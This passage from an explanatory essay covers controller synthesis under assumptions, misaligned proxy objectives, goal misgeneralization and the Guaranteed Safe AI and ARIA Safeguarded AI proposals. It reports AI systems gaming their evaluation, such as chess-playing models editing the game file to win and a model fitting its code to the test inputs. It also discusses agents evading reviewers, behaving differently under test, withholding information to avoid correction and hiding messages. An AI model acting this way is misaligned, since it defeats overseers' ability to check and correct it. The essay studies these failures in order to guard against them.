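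A specification can fail the test and still produce working controllers, as one of Conner and colleagues' specifications for a coffee machine did. They therefore also audit each controller for loops from which it can never reach its goal. The audit takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, and it flagged the delivery robot's controller. It checks only that the goal remains reachable, so a controller that passes may still never reach it.

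### What else a controller should do

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares such a controller to a coach who promises to win a match as long as no player gets injured, and then injures one of the players. The paper argues that correctness in the sense of $A \rightarrow G$ is only one of four goals. A controller should also try to meet its guarantees after an assumption fails, keep trying when it can't be sure of success, and help or at least allow the environment to meet the assumptions.

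They illustrate the differences by giving each outcome a score, of which only the order matters:

| Outcome | $A \rightarrow G$ | Guarantees first | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and guarantees both met | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only guarantees met | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Only assumptions met | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither met | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Blocking the door satisfies $A \rightarrow G$ as well as delivering does, but it gets the lowest cooperative score, below leaving the door free and delivering nothing.

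The "guarantees first" scores address controllers that stop working toward their guarantees once an assumption fails. The forklift's specification assumed that it would meet at most two obstacles between stations. An unsteady distance sensor sometimes reported more, and the forklift then drove on without stopping for obstacles. The forklift hadn't caused the assumption to fail, but the formula no longer required anything of it. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) warns that an agent that makes its assumption false loses its model of the world.

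GR(1) tools already remove part of the problem without extra work, because they require the controller to meet its safety guarantees for as long as the environment meets its safety assumptions. Suppose a specification assumes that a client makes infinitely many requests but never repeats one before receiving a grant. A controller that never grants anything prevents a second request, which makes the first assumption false. If the guarantee is a grant at the next step, this controller fails the stricter rule, because it misses the deadline before the client has violated any safety assumption. But if the guarantee is only that a grant will come eventually, the controller has no deadline to miss and still satisfies the specification. The door specification has no deadline either, so the stricter rule doesn't help there.

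Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches and found none that achieved all four goals.

### Leaving the environment able to meet its assumptions

Majumdar and colleagues keep the formula $A \rightarrow G$ but add a requirement on the controller, which they call *non-conflictingness*. Let $L_f$ be the set of infinite runs that are possible with controller $f$, let $L_A$ be the runs that meet the liveness assumptions, and let $\mathrm{pfx}$ stand for all the finite beginnings of a set of runs. The requirement is

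$$\mathrm{pfx}(L_f) = \mathrm{pfx}(L_f \cap L_A).$$

At every point in a run, there must still be some continuation that meets the assumptions. The parked robot fails this requirement because once it has parked for good, no continuation has the door opening infinitely often. The robot that stands clear passes even if nobody ever opens the door again, because at every point someone could still keep opening it.

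In general, no extra clause in the temporal formula can express this requirement, because a formula is true or false of a single run and the requirement depends on what else could have happened.

The synthesis algorithm therefore needs a fourth nested loop. The standard algorithm finds the winning states with three, each of which enlarges or shrinks a set of states until the set stops changing. In the new algorithm, while an assumption is unmet, the controller may wait in a state only if some possible next step, perhaps one the environment chooses, leads closer to the goal. This rules out parking a robot against the door for good, because no such step exists from there.

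With $k$ nested loops and $n$ states, the number of iterations grows as $n^{\lceil k/2 \rceil}$, which is $n^2$ for both three and four loops. In practice, the new algorithm was slower. Majumdar and colleagues tested both algorithms on mazes in which a robot had to keep visiting certain cells, assuming that a second robot would keep visiting others. In the smallest maze, the standard controller waited for the second robot to move out of the way, then occupied one of the cells the second robot needed to visit and stayed there.

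In a maze with 20 rows, the standard algorithm took 21 seconds to produce a controller with 64 states, while the new one took 201 seconds and produced a controller with 5,799 states. But the standard algorithm's speed and smaller controllers were of little use, because every controller it produced blocked the second robot.

The method doesn't cover limits on the environment that the model leaves out. Suppose the second robot has to return to its starting corner to recharge before it can cross the maze. The synthesized controller may leave the way across open but block the way back. The second robot can still reach its goal in the model, but the actual robot can't because its battery is flat.

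*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) uses a similar requirement, that controllers never prevent any assumption from holding. *Obliging games* are stricter, because the controller must meet its guarantees whether or not the environment meets its assumptions. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (Hausmann and Piterman, 2024) reduces the time needed to solve these games and the size of the resulting controllers.

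### Ranking correct controllers

Another approach is to score the correct controllers and ask for the best. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009) uses scores based on the long-run average reward per step. A designer can, for example, reward quick responses and penalize unnecessary ones. A controller's score depends on how well it does in the worst environment.

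For the delivery robot, an obvious score is the average number of deliveries per step. The parked robot scores 0. The robot that stands clear can also score 0, even if the environment meets its assumption. People could open the door at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which is infinitely often but less and less frequent. After 1,024 steps the door has opened 11 times, and after about a million steps 21 times, so the average tends to 0 and the two controllers tie.

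A penalty of 1 for every step spent against the door would distinguish the parked robot from the other, since their average penalties would be 1 and 0. But a designer would have to anticipate blocking to add this penalty, and could then repair the assumption instead.

The scores also make synthesis slower. For a single goal of the form "infinitely often", *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (2017) gives a time bound proportional to $n \cdot m \cdot W$, where $n$ is the number of states, $m$ the number of moves and $W$ the largest score. Finely graded scores need larger whole numbers, which raises the bound.

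### Specifications that no controller can meet

If the designer leaves out the assumption about the door, the specification is just $\Box\Diamond\,\text{deliver}$. No controller can meet it, because the environment can keep the door shut. Such a specification is called *unrealizable*. Many tools then produce a *counterstrategy*, a way for the environment to defeat every possible controller. Here the counterstrategy is to never open the door, and from this the designer can see which assumption is missing.

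A tool can also search for the missing assumption, but it may choose one that the controller can make false. If it proposed that the robot eventually stands clear of the door, the robot could satisfy the new specification by parking at the door forever. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) therefore requires that the environment be able to meet the assumption whatever the controller does. The designer's own repair, that the door opens infinitely often, fails this condition if the robot can block the door, but the version with the exception passes.

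Counterstrategies can be hard to read in practice. *Developing a Practical Reactive Synthesis Tool* (Ryzhyk and Walker, 2016) describes Termite, a device-driver synthesis tool that lets the user play against the counterstrategy. The user chooses the controller's moves and Termite chooses the environment's.

Their example is a jukebox with a mechanical arm that puts records on a turntable. One faulty model of the jukebox lacks the line that sets the arm moving, so no controller can play a record. When the user orders the arm to move, nothing happens, and stepping through the command reveals the missing line. The error was in the description of the environment, not in the controller's requirements.

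To play the controller's part, the user needs a good idea of what the controller should do. Ryzhyk and Walker conclude that synthesizing a driver takes similar knowledge and skills to writing one. They recommend adding features one at a time, so that failures are easier to trace. In all eight of their case studies, the specification was longer than the resulting program. The webcam driver, for example, was 113 lines long and needed a 487-line specification. The method therefore saves work only if developers can reuse much of the specification.

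Specifications that a controller could meet had gaps too. The first synthesized jukebox left the last record on the turntable, which delayed the next one. The developers usually found such behaviour easier to correct in the generated code than in the specification, and Termite checks that the edited program still meets the specification.

One counterstrategy in the forklift project had 3,735 states, and the program meant to let Maoz and Ringert explore it was too big to compile. They worked through a text version by hand and found that the lift motor could report twice that the same action had finished. The second report cancelled the controller's record that it had picked up cargo. Adding an assumption that ruled out repeated reports solved the problem.

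### Agents that change how they are judged

AI agents can also interfere with things their evaluators assumed would stay fixed. In a 2025 experiment, Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, asked language models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some models edited the file that stored the position to give themselves a winning one, and the engine resigned. A win is evidence of chess skill only if the position changes through legal moves alone, and these models broke that assumption. Agents that tamper with the timer in a speed test similarly break the assumption that the timer is accurate.

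The robot at the door breaks its assumption and no longer has to deliver anything, whereas the chess models broke theirs and still won. Writing the assumption into the specification as $A \rightarrow G$ would make this worse, because an agent could then satisfy the specification by corrupting the file, without winning.

The assumption here is a safety property, so a single illegal edit breaks it permanently. Majumdar and colleagues' requirement covers only liveness assumptions, but by the same idea, the guarantees should include a rule that the agent may change the position only by making a legal move.

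To check or enforce it, designers need a model of the environment that includes the file, the engine and everything else that affects the recorded result, and that shows which of these the agent can reach. A model containing only the board and the legal moves has no action for editing a file, so the test for well-separation would find nothing wrong. Similarly, the missing clause in the maximum example did no harm until the language included a plus sign.

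Non-conflictingness is better suited to assumptions about continuing oversight, such as that a reviewer keeps inspecting the agent's work. The agent could not permanently disable the logs, because every action would have to leave later inspection possible. But the model would also need to include how much the reviewer can read. Otherwise the agent could meet the requirement while producing far more output than anyone has time to check, just as the maze controller meets it by leaving open a route the other robot doesn't have the battery to take.

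## How far the methods carry over to trained AI systems

A perfect superoptimizer deletes the code that erases a password if the specification doesn't mention that step. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a similar result for agents that maximize an incomplete objective, so this part of the comparison between program synthesis and AI training has a mathematical basis. Other parts are weaker because training produces something very different from a program in a known language.

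### Objectives that leave something out

In the model, a person's utility $U(s)$ increases with each of the $L$ attributes of the world's state $s$. A robot changes the world to maximize a proxy $\tilde{U}$, which depends on only $J < L$ of these attributes. Resources are limited, so the state must satisfy $C(s) \le 0$. Since $C$ also increases with every attribute, a robot that has used up the resources can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

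If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower one of those attributes further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy's value.

This doesn't always leave the person worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. Suppose the floors are all 0 and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

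| | Ad revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises at first and then falls below its starting value.

The loss is limited here because the floors are at 0. Two conditions together guarantee an unlimited loss. First, for any level of utility $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or brings utility below $u$. Second, some attribute missing from the proxy must have a low enough floor. Optimization then eventually pushes the person's utility down to any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot optimizes. If the first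 condition fails, a robot could maximize some proxy forever without causing an unlimited loss.

Diminishing returns can satisfy the first condition. Suppose the robot can keep converting units of a person's well-being into units of ad revenue. Successive units of revenue are worth 4, 2, 1, ½ and so on to the person, while successive units of lost well-being are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The first trade leaves the person 3 better off, but after ten trades the person has gained about 8 and lost 1,023. If every unit were always worth 1, the robot could trade forever without leaving the person worse off.

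A proxy can also fail badly when it is only slightly wrong. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the reward is correct everywhere except at one intermediate state, which gives the agent a twentieth of the goal's reward. After reaching the goal, the agent must wait a very long time before it can earn more, so it gets more reward per step by staying in the intermediate state forever.

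### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a remedy in which the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. But this can also rule out useful changes. In the example, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units of resources, so the robot can't improve on the starting point without reducing one of them. It is also hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

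The second remedy is for the person to update the proxy at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself, because the robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the person can react. The only sure way to prevent this is to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot wastes nothing and lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise a rewarded one. The person rewards whichever attributes currently add the most utility per unit of resources, and changes the proxy when this ranking changes. If the steps are small enough, each one is an improvement.

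Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the robot trades the least valuable attribute for the most valuable and leaves the others alone. In the example, it could trade diversity for ad revenue until both are 5, then do the same with well-being and quality. Utility then reaches its maximum of 20.

The person here acts like the user who saw 5 returned as the maximum of 2 and 3 and added the missing clause. But the person has to notice changes in attributes that the proxy omits, and react faster than the robot changes the world. The robot must not interfere with the updates.

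### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that designers can't avoid the problem just by being more careful. It compares a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. Economists and legal scholars have long accepted that complete contracts are usually impossible. The parties can't foresee every situation, writing everything down costs too much, and a court can't verify some of the things that matter. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave questions open until they know more. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

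Incomplete contracts still work because people fill in the gaps. Suppose a company pays a worker only for moving boxes across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it, knowing that breaking it would be wrong and could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or guilt. A robot with the same terms as its reward knocks the vase over if that is the shortest route.

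Designers could penalize a robot that carries boxes for breaking vases, or for any change to its surroundings. But if the boxes contain medical equipment for an emergency, breaking a vase may be right, unless the vase is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that building in a fixed list of norms is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want AI systems to predict whether the surrounding community would condemn an action, and to count that against taking it.

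A FlashFill ranking does something similar on a small scale when it fills the gaps in one user's examples with other users' habits. But economics also shows that adding an accurately measured reward can make behaviour worse, whereas adding a correct clause to a logical specification can only remove unwanted programs. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. Similarly, designers of a self-driving car may have to weaken its reward for speed if they can't measure how well it cooperates with other drivers.

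### Where the comparison breaks down

These arguments assume that the robot maximizes the reward it receives. A trained model may not, which is one of several ways in which it differs from a synthesized program:

| | Program synthesis | Training an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A program in a language with defined rules | A network whose workings nobody designed in detail |
| If the objective is right | A complete verifier can confirm that the program meets it | The network may still have learned another goal |
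| Knowledge of the user and the checker | Whatever the designers build in | Learned, and often extensive |
| Situations to cover | Usually a defined set of inputs | Possibly anything people ask or the world presents |

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system does well in training but learns an unintended goal, which it then competently pursues in new situations (Shah, Varma and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022). This can happen even if the specification is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video-game agent that earned a reward if and only if it collected a coin. In training, the coin was at the end of the level, and the agent learned the goal of going there. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still went to the end.

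In synthesis terms, the reward was a correct specification for every level, but training applied it only to the levels the agent played, and both goals fit those. A level with the coin moved is a distinguishing input, and a verifier that used the reward as its specification would have found one. But no verifier can do this for a large network, and a developer has no list of other goals the network might have learned, so someone has to think of moving the coin.

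Greater ability doesn't necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts an agent that becomes incompetent in new situations with one that competently pursues the wrong goal. If an agent plans by predicting the results of its actions, better predictions reduce the first problem but make the second worse when the agent's idea of a good result is wrong.

Verifying the network directly could rule this out, but Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for current tools. Another option is to have an AI system turn what it has learned into ordinary code and verify that code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this as a research direction, but notes that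 while a physicist can program a method for steering a rocket, they can't program the method they use to recognize their mother. Many of the abilities that make neural networks useful are of the second kind.

### Knowing the user and the checker

The designers of a pragmatic synthesizer have to supply its model of the user, but a language model has already learned a lot about what people usually mean. It can probably infer that a request to move boxes doesn't include permission to break a vase, which is much of what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called for in 2018.

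The same kind of knowledge helps a model exploit its checker. SILO's network found what its verifiers missed by trial and error over many accepted programs, whereas GPT-5.5 could read the code that generated the test inputs and wrote its ReLU shortcut to match those inputs. Likewise, a model that knows people well enough to predict whether they would object to a broken vase can also predict whether they would notice the damage.

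A sorting program doesn't respond to being tested, so a test shows how it will treat the same input later. A trained model may recognize a test and behave differently in use, so even a thorough search that finds no counterexamples is weaker evidence for a model than for a sorting program.

Updating the proxy may also fail as a remedy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a robot that expects people to rewrite its reward may withhold information to preserve the current one. They suggest that a robot's willingness to seek human input might be a sign of alignment, since a misaligned robot loses more from being corrected. But counting its requests for help wouldn't be enough, because the robot could limit them to actions it and people already agree on.

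The methods may also be unable to recover a complete description of what people want, because there may not be one. A single user determined the set of acceptable programs, $U$, and could settle a doubtful case by answering a question. An AI system that acts in the world affects many people. They may disagree about the vase, and asking them more questions would reveal the disagreement but not settle it.

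### Guaranteed safe AI

One response is to put the machinery of verification around the AI system instead of trying to verify the system itself. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what the model leaves uncertain.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
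- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In one arrangement, the AI system proposes a plan, say for balancing an electricity grid, and the plan takes effect only if a verifier approves it. The network can remain opaque because its billions of parameters don't need to be verified. Even a system that has learned the wrong goal can't carry out a plan that fails the check.

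The case for the proposal rests largely on the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Testing is even less reliable if a system can recognize the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues compare current AI to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. They also argue that if specifications and assumptions were explicit, regulators and the public could challenge them.

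In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, one source of harm is that the robot keeps increasing its proxy without end. The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues also avoids this problem, because it requires a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely, leaving it no reason to keep optimizing. The specification still has to be accurate, and they acknowledge that a measure which usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for it.

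### Can anyone specify harm?

The most ambitious specification that Dalrymple and colleagues consider would encode everything people might want in every context. More modest ones are hand-written rules about limited properties, or logical formulas in which neural networks represent concepts such as "person". They admit that a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would be hard to formalize. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. AI systems could propose specifications and find cases where two of them differ, much as a synthesizer looks for distinguishing inputs, but people would still have to decide those cases.

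Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* supports the objection with the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and a chatbot's designers can't know where its answers will end up.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, largely accepts this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. She expects it to work better for electricity grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists already understand well. There, designers can specify which conditions the system must avoid without having to define harm in general.

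She also suggests proving that a proposed solution is the only correct one. A hostile AI could then convey at most one bit of information, by giving the answer or refusing to. This is the uniqueness check for weak specifications, used here to stop a system from hiding messages in its choice among correct answers. But many useful tasks have more than one good answer. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how much economically valuable work would fit such a restriction, and how anyone could specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology.

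### Can anyone model the world?

A proof about a model applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. Dickson gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check its software for bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about whether a faulty transistor might stop the computer. Dickson's essay cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in a Mars mission, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the proposal moves the problem into the world model without solving it.

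Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. For instance, a model may only bound a temperature below 50 degrees, in which case the proof must hold for every temperature below 50. Researchers in formal methods call such a model a *sound over-approximation* because it allows everything that could really happen, and perhaps some things that couldn't.

The two sides apply these arguments to DNA synthesis machines. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In reply, Ammann proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect people. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it needs far less computation.

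The narrower test is more plausible but covers less. Dickson notes that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a person's cells, and a test of whether a virus can enter cells by itself wouldn't address that. The test would have to be one of several rules, and someone would have to think of the others.

The world model's errors also matter more when a system searches for plans that pass verification. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof covering $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 0.1%, that is at least 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. But this bound applies only if $\epsilon$ holds for the plans the AI actually proposes. A planner could select plans that look good only because the world model is wrong about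 them, just as SILO's network came to produce programs that its verifiers misclassified. Yu (2026) reviews the literature in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish that a world model is safe to use.

Ammann's main safeguard is to monitor the system while it runs. If observations depart from the model's predictions, a simpler backup controller takes over. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still recover the situation over the next few steps, which is much easier than proving a long plan safe. Monitoring is useful even alongside a proof, because the proof assumes the world model is correct and monitoring tests that assumption. One critic of the post, who calls monitoring an excellent idea, is therefore too harsh in saying it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But monitoring helps only if the error shows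 up before the damage is beyond repair.

Ammann and her co-authors also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. Writing assumptions down is an advantage when people can inspect them, though it doesn't make them true.

### The programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple initially led the programme, which aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits for a particular application (ARIA, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024).

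In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialized AI for this work. General-purpose models had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moves the £18 million set aside for the specialized AI into open-source tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also thinks an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time. The programme, which ends in late 2027, therefore focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

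Formal verification has its best record in software. An earlier American programme, HACMS, produced verified components that withstood sustained attacks by security experts, including on a helicopter with people on board. The obstacle was the expert labour the proofs required, and AI can now do much of it. One of Dalrymple's first targets was a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems. It would help defend against attacks by AI systems or people using them, but it wouldn't make the AI systems themselves safe.

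Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will train models with the new tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he argues that a proof checker is much harder to reward-hack than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. This is true of errors in the program, but a proof checker doesn't catch errors in the specification. For example, Lean accepted a proof for the sorting program that always returned an empty list.

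According to Ammann's plan, as AI takes over more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people will have to understand and check both. The programme is therefore also funding work on tools that expose hidden assumptions and surprising cases, and on ways for people who disagree about acceptable risks to agree on a specification. How much of this work AI can do still depends partly on how reliable and well aligned the models are, which Ammann lists among the programme's open questions.
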